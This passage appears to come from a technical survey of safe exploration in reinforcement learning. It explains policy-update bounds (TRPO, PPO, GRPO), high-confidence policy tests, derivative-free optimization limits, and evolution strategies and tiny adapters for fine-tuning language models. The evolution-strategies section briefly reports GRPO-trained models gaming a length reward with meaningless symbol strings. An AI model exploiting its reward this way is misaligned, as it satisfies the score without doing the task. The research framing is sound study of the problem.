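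These changes remove the guarantee of improvement, but the method worked well in simulation. TRPO taught three simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, while an older method with a fixed penalty could not get the hopper or the walker to move forward. On a simple pole-balancing task, where it was also possible to enforce the limit in every situation, the stricter version learned only somewhat more slowly. The robots were free to fall over thousands of times, so these experiments show efficient learning but did not test whether the policies tried along the way were safe.

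*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) prove that a weaker guarantee still holds when only the average divergence is limited. Performance can fall in one update by at most √(2 × limit) × γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest expected advantage or disadvantage of the new policy in any situation. For a limit of 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 1, this bound is about 1,400 points. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out no possible fall at these settings.

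### Clipping, reference models and group scores

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), published in 2017, drops the explicit limit. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and pushing that ratio beyond a set range doesn't improve the objective any further. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, raising the probability of a successful action from 50% improves the objective only up to 60%. If the new policy has made an unsuccessful action more likely, the objective keeps its full slope, so the update can still correct the mistake.

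*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes clipping as a way for PPO to limit the size of its updates. The limit is indirect because clipping only removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set range. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many actions, so a change made for one action can still push another's probability outside the range. Papini and colleagues write that TRPO "cannot be considered safe" and that PPO is even further from the original theory.

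Clipping and trust regions limit how far each update moves the policy, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. So developers of language models often add a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The learner then maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence. The optimal policy multiplies each action's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the two-action example, if the reference model chooses each action half the time, the probability of A can rise to at most 73% when β is 0.1 and 52.5% when β is 1. The penalty also discourages changes that would correct the reference model's faults.

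PPO normally trains a second network to predict rewards and uses the predictions as baselines. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024 for language models, doesn't use this second network. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and the baseline is their average score. Each answer's own score is part of that average, so the baseline depends on the action taken. On average, this multiplies the gradient by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction, so with eight answers per prompt the gradient is 12.5% smaller.

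A more practical drawback of the group average is that the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers score the same, because every difference from the average is zero. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no success. This is a milder form of the problem in Kakade and Langford's row of 50 positions.

Some developers now leave out the reference penalty to save computation. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, tested this on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, training only a small set of added parameters (a low-rank adapter). In short runs on reasoning tasks, the models kept their accuracy without the penalty, and the divergence grew with the size of the adapter. The team also derived a bound on the divergence for a single-layer network, which they present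 as an intuition for real models rather than a guarantee. Accuracy on reasoning problems is also a poor measure of what the penalty may protect, such as a model's refusal of dangerous requests, which is rarely needed.

### What remains of the guarantee in current work

Research on language models still starts from the 2015 bound. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to justify keeping each new policy close to the one that produced the data. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) states that raising predicted performance guarantees a true improvement as long as the deviation is controlled. This holds only if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty for deviating and the prediction is accurate, but in practice the prediction comes from a finite batch of noisy scores.

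The theorem in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that contains the largest divergence over all prompts, but the algorithm limits an average over sampled prompts. Nobody can compute the largest divergence over every prompt that users might write. Long answers add to the difficulty, because the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token (a word or part of a word). Even a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand tokens, a hundred times the limit that TRPO uses for a single action.

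Conservative policy iteration has the same problem with neural networks. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) developed it further in *Safe Policy Iteration*, but *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that neither method has a version that guarantees improvement at every step once a function approximator, such as a neural network, replaces an exact table of values. Even unlimited data would not restore this guarantee, because the approximator may be unable to represent the true values.

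For today's large networks, the theory gives a good reason to take small steps and a rough idea of what their size should depend on, but it does not prove that any particular update will improve the policy.

### Choosing the step and the batch so that a decline is unlikely

For simpler policies, Pirotta and colleagues showed in 2013 how to choose a step size that guarantees improvement. Their method covered bell-curve policies, and Papini and colleagues extended it to a wider class of policies and to gradients estimated from noisy trials. Both groups assume that the reward reflects every kind of harm. If the first policy is safe and no update lowers the average reward, every later policy is also safe by that standard.

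Their argument rests on a number Λ that limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. A step Δθ then improves performance by at least Δθ · ∇J − (Λ/2)‖Δθ‖², where the first term is the gain expected from the slope and the second is the most that curvature can take away. With an exact gradient, the best step size is 1/Λ. With an estimated one, the method halves the step size to 1/(2Λ) and keeps collecting trials until

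N ≥ 4ν²/(r‖ĝ‖²),

where ν² is the variance of a single trial's gradient estimate and r is the accepted risk of a decline. These choices give the largest guaranteed improvement per trial.

In the two-action example, with the baseline and a 5% risk, the formula requires 7,840 trials before the first step, exactly 20 times 392. The factor of 20 is 1/r, which comes from Chebyshev's inequality and is conservative because the inequality holds for noise of any shape. Papini and colleagues' general formula gives Λ = 1.5 for this policy, so the first step is also conservative, raising the probability of A from 50% to about 50.2%. As learning approaches the best policy, the gradient shrinks and the required batches grow.

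The 2019 paper acknowledges the concern about the number of trials and contains no experiments. In later simulations by the same group, performance rose steadily, as the theory requires. But on a pole-balancing task, an ordinary policy gradient with the same step size and no guarantee showed no significant declines either, which suggests that the settings were more conservative than necessary.

### Testing a policy before adopting it

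Another approach lets the learner propose any change but tests the change before adopting it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed this in 2015 as high-confidence policy improvement. The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to find a promising candidate and the other to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, and it adopts the candidate only if this bound is above a threshold the user sets. The split matters because a candidate chosen for its good scores on some data will look better on those data than it really is.

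Suppose the current policy succeeds 55% of the time and a candidate truly succeeds 60% of the time. For the candidate to have an 80% chance of passing a test that carries a 5% risk of adopting a policy that is no better, it needs about 600 trials. That risk applies to each test, so a system that tests twenty candidates, each no better than the current policy, has a 64% chance of adopting at least one of them. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across all twenty tests means allowing only 0.25% per test, which requires about 1,300 trials per candidate.

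The test estimates the candidate's performance from trials of earlier policies, because running the candidate 600 times to find out whether it is safe would mean taking the risk the test is meant to avoid. It reweights those earlier trials by importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did for rare harms. This works best when the candidate resembles the policies that produced the data, so here too, small changes are easier to approve.

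In 2019 Thomas and a larger group generalized the idea to any behaviour that a user can define and measure, and gave insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients as one application. If no candidate passes, the algorithm returns no solution. That result is common and appropriate when data are scarce, but the system then learns nothing. Because this kind of test doesn't depend on how the learner found the candidate, it can be applied after PPO or any other method without its own guarantee.

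### When a small change does great harm

Most of these methods measure a change by how much it alters the probabilities of actions, but the harm a change does depends on which actions it affects and in which situations.

Averaging can hide a large change in a rare situation. Suppose heatwave afternoons make up 1% of the situations a cooling controller meets. An average limit of 0.01 allows an update that changes nothing else to raise the probability of one action on those afternoons from 50% to 96%. If that action closes a vent, the building may overheat on the days when cooling matters most.

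Even a limit that applies in every situation allows large relative changes to rare actions. For example, the controller of the vaccine store might switch the cooling off for a day with a probability of 0.1%, or about once in three years. An update that raises this to 1%, or more than three times a year, has a divergence of only 0.007. Clipping would not reliably prevent this increase, because it acts only on actions that occur in the batch, and a batch of 100 days has a 90% chance of containing no day with the cooling off.

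If the score counts only electricity, switching the cooling off improves the score and would pass every test described in this section. A separate limit on temperature is needed to prevent this. If the score also includes the spoiled stock, a loss of 10,000 points raises A_max, and the 2015 bound reduces the permitted change in proportion. TRPO's fixed limit leaves out A_max, so it allows the same change in a vaccine store as in an office.

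## Why do more adjustable parameters usually mean more trials?

The cooling controller has ten settings, and the operator wants to know which way to move each one. She could test them one at a time, comparing a low and a high value of each. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 392 days per value, so one setting would take 784 days and all ten would take 7,840 days, or more than 21 years.

Varying all ten together is much faster. Each morning she tosses a coin for each setting to choose its low or high value. After 784 days, each setting has spent about 392 days at each value, so the same days give her ten comparisons. If the effects add up without interacting, the other nine settings affect both averages equally in the long run. With effects of 2 points each, they increase the variance of a day's score only from 100 to 109. If the settings do interact, for example because an early start helps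 only when the fans run slowly, she learns each setting's average effect but not the best combination.

By this measure, ten settings need no more trials than one, but each of the ten estimates has its own error. After N days, each estimated effect has a variance of 4σ²/N, so the squared errors of d effects add up to about 4dσ²/N. This total matters when she uses the estimates to move all the settings at once. If every setting has an effect of 2 points, the gain from moving them all grows in proportion to d, as the error does. If the extra settings contribute little, the error grows without a matching gain, and she needs trials in proportion to d to keep the error from growing.

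### Why a limit on the total change adds another factor of d

The joint experiment makes ten full-sized changes to the building's settings at once. The operator may not want that, because together they could use up her 2-degree margin, and because a slope measured over a large change may not describe the score near the present settings. Suppose she caps the total change at c, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each of the d settings can then move up or down by only c/√d.

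Let rᵢ be +1 when setting i moves up and −1 when it moves down, and let gᵢ be the slope she wants to know. If J is the average score at the present settings, a day's score is

score = J + (c/√d) × (g₁r₁ + … + g_d r_d) + noise.

To estimate gᵢ, she multiplies each day's score by rᵢ√d/c and averages over N days. The other settings' terms average to zero, which leaves gᵢ. The noise is also multiplied by √d/c, so it adds a variance of dσ²/(c²N) to each estimate. Over d settings this sums to d²σ²/(c²N). To keep the total squared error at E, she needs

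N = d²σ²/(c²E).

One factor of d comes from the number of slopes, and the other from the smaller movement of each setting.

In the building, if the cap equals one setting's full change, each of the ten settings can move only 32% as far as before. An effect of 2 points shrinks to 0.63, and detecting it takes 7,840 days. This is no faster than testing the settings one at a time, because a setting tested alone can change by the full amount. Reducing the total squared error to that of a single setting takes 78,400 days, or more than 200 years.

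### Lower bounds

Choosing tests more cleverly does not, in general, remove the factor of d². The main proof is in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012). The loss to be minimized is the reward with its sign reversed. It is bowl-shaped, with curvature between 0.5 and 3.5 in every direction. Its lowest point is within distance 1 of the origin, and its slope within that distance is at most 4. Each trial returns one value with fresh, independent noise. For any method and any number of trials T, some loss of this kind leaves an expected shortfall of at least 0.004 × d/√T or 0.004, whichever is smaller. Reaching an expected shortfall of ε therefore requires on the order of d²/ε² trials. The constant is too small for planning a schedule, but the growth rate is exact for this class because a method from 2010 achieves it. The bound also holds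 for convex losses in general, since they include these bowl-shaped losses.

In the proof, the best value of each setting is either +μ or −μ, and the learner doesn't know which. Choosing the wrong sign adds an amount of order μ² to the loss, so errors in many of the d settings add about dμ². The loss is shaped so that the two possibilities differ by at most order μ² wherever the learner tests. A total shortfall of ε is ε/d per setting, and by the inverse-square law, detecting a difference that small takes about (d/ε)² trials.

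Quadratic losses are easier because the gap between two quadratics with slightly different lowest points grows with distance, so a learner can tell them apart by testing far from both. Shamir proves that order d²/ε trials are necessary and sufficient for quadratic losses, as long as the learner can test far enough away. Halving the distance at which it may test quadruples the bound on the number of trials. An operator who keeps all her tests close to the installer's settings therefore loses much of the advantage.

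Distant tests also score poorly, so even for quadratics the total regret still grows in proportion to d√T. Regret grows at the same rate in linear bandits, a standard model in which the reward is a weighted sum of the settings, with unknown weights. At this rate, doubling the number of settings doubles the regret, and keeping the average regret below ε takes about d²/ε² trials. The regret of choosing among d separate options grows only as √(dT). With d = 100 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The best possible regret for linear rewards also depends on the shape of the permitted range, and some ranges allow the lower √(dT) rate.

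The slightly earlier *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives a lower bound of order dσ²/ε² trials for strongly convex losses, while its method needs about d³σ²/ε². Shamir's d² lies between the two. The 2012 method adjusts one setting at a time and uses only answers of "better" or "worse". With bell-curve noise, the number of trials grows with 1/ε², just as it does with full scores. If the answers were correct with the same probability however close the options were, the number would grow only with the square of log(1/ε).

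Part of the dependence on d remains even without noise. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, studies methods that make no random choices and receive the exact value of a convex loss, which may have sharp corners. These methods need on the order of d²/log d evaluations to come within a small multiple of 1/√d of the best value, while methods that also receive the slope need only order d. Shamir's bound for noisy scores is of order d³ at the same accuracy. Kerger credits an AI model with the proof and reports that Lean, a proof-checking program, verified it.

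### Scoring two settings under the same noise

If the operator could replay a day with the same weather and people, she could run two versions of the controller on it and subtract one score from the other. A simulator can do this by reusing the same random numbers, a technique called common random numbers. Theorists call this kind of comparison two-point feedback. In the ordinary case, which they call one-point feedback, every trial has new noise. Running two versions on different days is still one-point feedback, because the noise doesn't cancel.

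The analysis by Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, uses a random direction Z and a small distance u. If F(θ; x) is the loss at settings θ under noise x, the gradient estimate is

ĝ = Z × (F(θ + uZ; x) − F(θ; x))/u.

If the noise differed between the two terms, dividing by a small u would greatly magnify the difference in noise. With the same noise in both, u can be almost zero, and the fraction becomes the slope in direction Z. Averaged over random directions, the estimate equals the full gradient. A single direction gives only one number about d slopes, so the squared size of the estimate is about d times that of the gradient. The method therefore needs on the order of d/ε² trials, which Duchi and colleagues prove is the best possible rate. One-point feedback needs at least d²/ε².

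The constants matter at small d. For a slope of at most 1, noise with a variance of 1 and a starting distance of at most 1, the one-point lower bound is d²/(16ε²). The two-point method needs about 4d/ε² pairs if the loss is smooth. At ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000, that is at least 6.25 million trials against about 400,000 pairs. At d = 10 the figures are 625 and 4,000, so the formulas do not show that pairing helps a ten-setting controller. (It may still help, since the first figure is a minimum that no method may reach and the second is a guarantee that a method may beat.)

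Scoring more than two versions under each draw of the noise reduces the number of draws, but the total number of scores is still on the order of d/ε². The advantage of scoring two versions under the same draw mostly disappears when the loss is linear. A linear loss has the same slope everywhere, so the learner can take large steps without distorting its estimate of the slope, and large steps make the noise matter less.

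Real buildings can't replay a day, and running the two versions in similar wings removes only the noise that the wings share.

### What existing methods need

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for problems with known constraints, where the operator knows the permitted range of every setting in advance. The last column is a simple calculation from the paper's formulas.

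| Type of loss and method | Feedback | Order of trials | If d doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, steps projected back into the range | one-point | d²/ε³ | × 4 |
| Strongly convex (curvature at least μ), same method | one-point | d²/(με²) | × 4 |
| Convex, tests drawn from an adaptive distribution | one-point | d³/ε² (conjectured) | × 8 |
| Convex, no projections | one-point | d⁴/ε⁴ | × 16 |
| Non-convex | two-point | d/ε⁴ | × 2 |
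| Lower bound for convex losses | one-point | d²/ε² | × 4 |

The non-convex row is not directly comparable with the others, because a non-convex loss can have many valleys and the method is only guaranteed to find a point where small changes no longer help much. For convex losses, the first row differs from the lower bound by a factor of 1/ε, which is 100 at ε = 0.01. The numbers rise further when the operator has to discover limits through trials, such as the effect of each setting on the warmest room.

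The number of trials can grow much faster with d in Gaussian-process search. A Gaussian process predicts the score at untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the search uses both to choose the next trial. Given a suitable model, it can find the best settings in the whole range, while methods that follow a slope may stop at settings that are only better than those nearby. However, the number of trials may grow exponentially with d for the most common models, as Usmanova and colleagues note. If the model assumes only that similar settings give similar scores, the learner must explore every region where the best policy could be. With ten distinguishable levels per setting, the number of combinations grows from 100 for two settings to 10 billion for ten, though the search rarely needs to try them all.

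*Performance-Driven Controller Tuning via Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) states that, in practice, this kind of search usually works well with fewer than about 20 parameters. The ten-setting controller is well within this range, but even a small neural network is far outside it.

### Perturbing parameters or perturbing actions

Policy gradient methods usually vary a policy's actions. The alternative is to change the parameters at the start of a trial, keep them fixed until the end, and use only the total score. Evolution strategies do this by perturbing all the parameters at random and averaging the perturbations, weighted by their scores.

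The number of trials needed can grow with the number of parameters, d, when a method perturbs parameters, and with the length of each trial when it perturbs actions. Vemula and colleagues measure progress by the squared length of the gradient, which is close to zero where no small change helps. To reduce it to ε, their method for perturbing parameters needs at most order d²/ε³ trials, or d²/ε² when there is almost no noise. Their method for perturbing actions needs at most order p²H⁴/ε⁴, where H is again the trial length and p is how many numbers make up an action. This bound doesn't depend on d because the designer can calculate how the policy's actions depend on its parameters, and needs trials only to estimate how the actions affect the reward.

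Ignoring constants, the two noisy bounds imply that perturbing actions takes fewer trials than perturbing parameters when d is greater than pH²/√ε. Suppose the ten parameters belong to a rule that sets one fan speed every quarter of an hour, so that p = 1 and a day has H = 96 decisions. At ε = 0.01 the threshold is about 92,000 parameters, so the operator should perturb the ten parameters. If instead a neural network with 100,000 parameters reads the weather forecast and chooses one start time each morning, then H = 1 and the threshold is only 10, so it is much better to perturb the start time.

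These thresholds are rough because both formulas are upper limits for particular algorithms. The action method in the analysis alters one action per trial, at a random moment, so it learns less from each trial than REINFORCE, which uses every action. It also can't use two-point feedback, because in a random environment two runs may be in different situations by the time the action is altered.

Experiments by Vemula and colleagues fit the general pattern. They tested two tasks in which each trial was a single decision. In the first, a network with 21,840 parameters guessed which digit a handwritten image showed, and received +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. REINFORCE, which explores by varying actions, learned faster than augmented random search, which varies parameters. In the second, which involved predicting a number from a list of inputs, the parameter method got worse as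 the list grew, but the action methods did not.

The tests of longer trials used two simulated robots, a swimmer and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Their linear policies had 16 and 102 parameters respectively (inputs times outputs). Perturbing actions worked better in short trials, but perturbing parameters worked clearly better in longer ones, up to the 200-step maximum tested. The standard versions of these tasks run for as many as 1,000 steps, which may explain why perturbing parameters, a simple random search, had beaten more elaborate methods on them. With only two robots, the tests support the direction of the theory but can't confirm the fourth power of H.

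The two approaches can be combined. Lei and colleagues perturb a controller's parameters repeatedly within a trial and use a second network to estimate how well each stretch went, so each trial gives feedback on many perturbations. The method does not need to calculate how actions depend on parameters, which is difficult for many industrial controllers. In simulations of a car keeping its distance and following a path, it learned more efficiently than Gaussian-process search and a widely used evolution strategy. Lei and colleagues also note that adding independent noise to every action makes a machine jitter, which wears it out. Keeping parameters fixed for longer produces smoother movements, but it also means that a bad set is used for longer.

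### When only a few directions matter

Some methods that use only scores succeed with far more parameters than these bounds seem to allow. For example, a few hundred steps can alter an image so that it fools a classifier, even though the image has thousands of pixels. One explanation is that most possible changes hardly affect the score.

In *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023), this idea becomes a formal quantity, the effective dimension. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_d measure how strongly the loss curves in d perpendicular directions. The definition is

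ED_α = the largest value, over all settings θ, of σ₁^α + σ₂^α + … + σ_d^α.

With α = 1, ED₁ is the sum of the curvatures. If no curvature exceeds L, the sum is at most dL, and it equals dL only if every curvature is L. Suppose two of the ten cooling settings have a curvature of 1 and the other eight have 0.01. Then dL is 10, but ED₁ is 2.08, so the problem behaves almost as if it had two settings. For 1,000 parameters whose curvatures fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, ED₁ is about 7.5. If they fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, ED₁ stays below 1.65 however many parameters there are.

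The main theorems of Yue and colleagues concern quadratic losses and a method that compares two scores along a random direction. For convex quadratics, they reduce the earlier limit of order dL/ε evaluations to ED₁/ε, where ED₁ is the sum of the curvatures. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction, they reduce (dL/μ) × log(1/ε) to (ED₁/μ) × log(1/ε). The random direction still causes errors in all d parameters, but an error along a flat direction barely changes the loss. Weighting each error by the curvature replaces dL with ED₁, and the method can safely take larger steps. For linear regression on data of limited size, ED₁ doesn't grow with d.

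However, these results assume exact scores or a very small error, so they do not apply to a building with 10 points of daily noise. Outside quadratics, the number of trials still depends partly on d. For general smooth convex losses, the new bound is of order ED₁/₂/√ε + d/ε^(2/7), compared with d/√ε before. At ε = 0.0001, the new bound would be only about seven times smaller than the old one, even if the effective dimension were negligible. The paper's evidence that real problems have few curved directions is limited to two examples, a regression and a small neural network, both on images of handwritten digits.

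A simpler method, *Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues, 2019), takes random steps and keeps one only if the score improves. If only k of the d directions affect the score, the number of evaluations grows with k × log d instead of d, even without identifying those directions. Steps can be larger in this case because movement in the other directions doesn't change the score. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, k × log d is about 21. If the other directions change the score by up to δ, the fast progress lasts until the score is within about 60δkQ of the best possible, where Q is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature among the k directions. With k = 2 and Q = 5, that gap is 600 times δ, so even small effects can slow progress near the end.

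This method also assumes exact scores, and its basic form is a poor choice for safe exploration. The right step size isn't known in advance, so each round tries a series of sizes, starting with the largest the designer allows. The building has to run all of them, even though the method keeps only the best result.

A low effective dimension also doesn't show that a search is safe, because a setting that barely affects the objective can still affect safety. How often the vaccine store's cooling unit defrosts may hardly affect the electricity bill but strongly affect the temperature of the stock, and a random search varies that setting as much as any other.

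## Why can language models with billions of parameters still learn from rewards?

Several groups have improved language models the size of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7.6 billion parameters, using somewhere between ten thousand and twelve million scored answers. Yet the bounds in the last section seem to rule out improving such a model by perturbing all its parameters and looking only at the scores. At ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 760 billion, even when the learner can score two versions under the same noise. With new noise in every trial, d²/ε² is about 5.8 × 10²¹.

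The results are consistent with the bounds, which give the number of trials needed to get close to the best policy on the hardest problems in a broad class. The experiments start from models that have already learned from text much of what the task requires, and they show an improvement that may still be far from the best possible. But these differences don't explain why the improvement takes so few trials.

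### Thirty perturbed copies at a time

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied evolution strategies to all the parameters of models with 0.5 to 8 billion of them. In each iteration, their program makes N = 30 copies of the current model. For copy i it draws a random number from a bell curve for every parameter, multiplies these numbers (together called εᵢ) by σ = 0.001 and adds them to the parameters. All 30 copies then answer the same problems. They always choose the most likely next token, so a copy's answers don't vary by chance. The program converts each copy's score into a z-score Zᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of the 30, and updates the model:

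θ ← θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Copies that score above average pull the model towards their perturbation, and those below average push it away.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With evolution strategies, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO and 54.2% for the better of two GRPO versions. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, rose from 0.1% to 14.4%, while the policy gradient methods never got it above 0.5%. Each method could score up to about 3 million answers (200 problems × 30 copies × 500 iterations). In most cases, evolution strategies matched the policy gradient results with less than a fifth of the answers.

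This comparison used one kind of puzzle, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout, while for each model they gave PPO and GRPO the best of four combinations of step size and reference penalty. That should favour PPO and GRPO, but four combinations is a small search for methods that the team found sensitive to their settings.

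The population of 30 copies was the bigger surprise. Qiu and colleagues write that earlier studies used 10,000 copies or more on far smaller networks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,440 as the largest population in the best-known of those studies, which is still 48 times as many as 30.

A second test rewarded short answers. With a weak reference penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward. Evolution strategies did not do this in any of the reported runs, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour a way of exploiting the reward only if it works across many slightly perturbed versions of the model. That would protect only against exploits that stop working when the model changes slightly, and the test used only two prompts for training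 and eight for evaluation.

### Why a mostly random update still helps

Thirty random directions can't give an accurate estimate of a slope in 7 billion dimensions. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues calculated how inaccurate the resulting update is. They are from the same laboratory as most of Qiu's team.

Each perturbation εᵢ has a component uᵢ along the direction in which the score rises fastest, and a remainder spread over the other d − 1 directions. Suppose the score changes in a straight line with the parameters and contains no noise. A copy's z-score is then simply uᵢ, so the update moves the model along the useful direction by α times the average of uᵢ². This average is 1, which makes the useful part of the update α. The remainders have nothing to do with the scores and partly cancel in the sum, leaving a random part of typical length

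α√((d − 1)/N).

For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, that is about 15,000 times the useful part.

Adding copies shrinks the random part of an update but doesn't enlarge the useful part. Once the random part is too small to do harm, adding more copies doesn't increase the gain per update. When Dailey and colleagues computed updates from the same checkpoints with different numbers of copies, the improvement rose at first and levelled off at around 30 copies.

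How much harm the random part does depends on how strongly the score curves. Let g be the length of the slope, S the sum of the curvatures in all directions, K the sum of their squares, and v the variance of the noise in a copy's score. The expected improvement from one update is then approximately

αg²/√(g² + σ²K/2 + v/σ²) − α²S/(2N).

The second term is the drop in score caused by the random movement. The number of parameters affects it only through S, the effective dimension from the last section. With α = 0.0005, as in these experiments, and a score between 0 and 1, the drop would be about 29 if all 7 billion directions had a curvature of 1, far more than any possible gain. If the curvatures added up to a million, it would be 0.004. So the method can work on a huge model if nearly all directions are almost flat, and the results suggest that this holds for fine-tuning pretrained models.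 Qiu and colleagues had already guessed at a similar explanation.

### When every copy is worse than the original

Dailey and colleagues also measured how many copies outscored their parent, the model they came from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, with 800 problems, 30 copies and 500 iterations. Early on, a good share of the copies outscored the parent. Partway through training this share fell to zero, but the parent kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2 7B, another language model, and with a network of 60,000 parameters trained from a random start to recognize handwritten digits.

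This can happen because an update is much shorter than a perturbation. A perturbation has length σ√d, or about 84 in these runs, while an update has length α√(d/N), or about 7.6. The reduction in score from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times larger for a perturbed copy than for the update. If curvature lowers each copy's score by 12 points, it reduces the gain from the update by only 0.1 points. In so many dimensions, all perturbations have almost exactly the same length, so if the curvature is similar in most directions, it lowers the copies' scores by similar amounts. The differences between their scores therefore still show which directions raise the score.

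To check this, the team took 300 perturbations and rescaled each to several lengths. Perturbations that did relatively well far from the parent also tended to do relatively well close to it, where some beat the parent. In another test, the team moved the parent a short way towards only the best of the 30 copies. This improved the model, but clearly less than the weighted sum did.

When the perturbation size σ was a tenth or a quarter of its usual value, some copies did outperform the parent, but the parent learned much less. Each copy answers the same way every time, but tiny changes to the parameters make the score jump irregularly. These jumps act like noise (v in the formula), and over a short distance they are much larger than the effect of the slope.

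A bad copy does no damage on Sudoku puzzles. But if the copies were answering real users, nearly every answer could come from a model worse than the one the developer already had, even while the parent's training curve kept rising. The strict definition of safe exploration counts every executed policy, so the parent's curve can't show whether training meets it. The developer could reduce σ to protect the users, but would then need more trials, as the cooling operator did when she kept her variations small. The loss from curvature would also affect any other measured behaviour. For example, every copy could be less likely to refuse dangerous requests without any change in a score that counts only solved puzzles.

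### Populations of two

The method may need fewer than thirty copies. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) tried two perturbations per iteration, adding and subtracting each one to make four models. They scored each model on 16 problems per iteration for 200 iterations, or 12,800 answers in all.

When Cho and Han used z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero for all three sizes of Qwen2.5 they trained, on both grade-school mathematics and question classification. They traced the collapse to the z-scores, which are always +1 and −1 when there are only two numbers to compare, however close the numbers are. A lucky difference of one answer therefore moves the model as far as a real difference of ten. When they used the raw differences instead, small differences led to small steps and none of the runs collapsed. The 1.5-billion-parameter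 model's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from about 47% to about 55%.

Ties set another limit on how small the population can be. If both models in a pair solve the same number of problems, that pair contributes nothing. Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

q ≈ 1/√(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

where B is the number of problems per batch, p the model's accuracy and ρ the correlation between the two models' successes. The estimate was within 0.02 of the measured rate on average. For the 1.5-billion model, q was about 19%, so both pairs tied in less than 4% of iterations. At an accuracy of 1%, the formula (which is only rough at such extremes) gives 93%, and most iterations would teach the model nothing.

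Training with a small population therefore depends on the model already succeeding fairly often. The 0.5-billion-parameter model, which started at about 31% on the mathematics problems, avoided collapse with raw differences but did not improve. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model of the same size got worse late in training with populations of 8 and 16, but kept improving with populations of 32 and 64. The choice between populations of 16 and 64 mattered much less for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

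### Thirteen trained parameters

Another way to study the puzzle is to train very few parameters. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix in the model, and training changes only the thin ones. Even the thinnest possible adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family has about 3 million parameters.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this number much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces W with

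W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many matrices in the model can share. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) brought the model to 91% accuracy, and training 120 brought it to 95%.

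The size of this improvement depends on the baseline, and the paper gives two. The text compares the 91% with a baseline of 76%, a gain of 15 points. A table of results from a second training set-up lists the same untrained model at 88.2% and the version with 13 trained parameters at 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The 88.2% comes from another team's evaluation, so different prompts or scoring may explain why the baselines differ. In the same table, 76.0% is the score of the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters.

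Harder problems provide better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averages 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 parameters trained and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion trained. Training 13 parameters therefore achieves about two thirds of the gain from training them all, and training 196 achieves 87%.

Morris and colleagues think that the model already has the knowledge it needs and mainly has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They also warn that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to perform equally well, and hardly improved with fewer than five parameters. All the tasks were mathematical, so the finding may not extend to other tasks.

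Training on worked solutions was much less effective at this size, reaching only 83% with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues argue that a worked solution contains many details that are irrelevant to correctness, and the model has to use its few parameters to imitate them all, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

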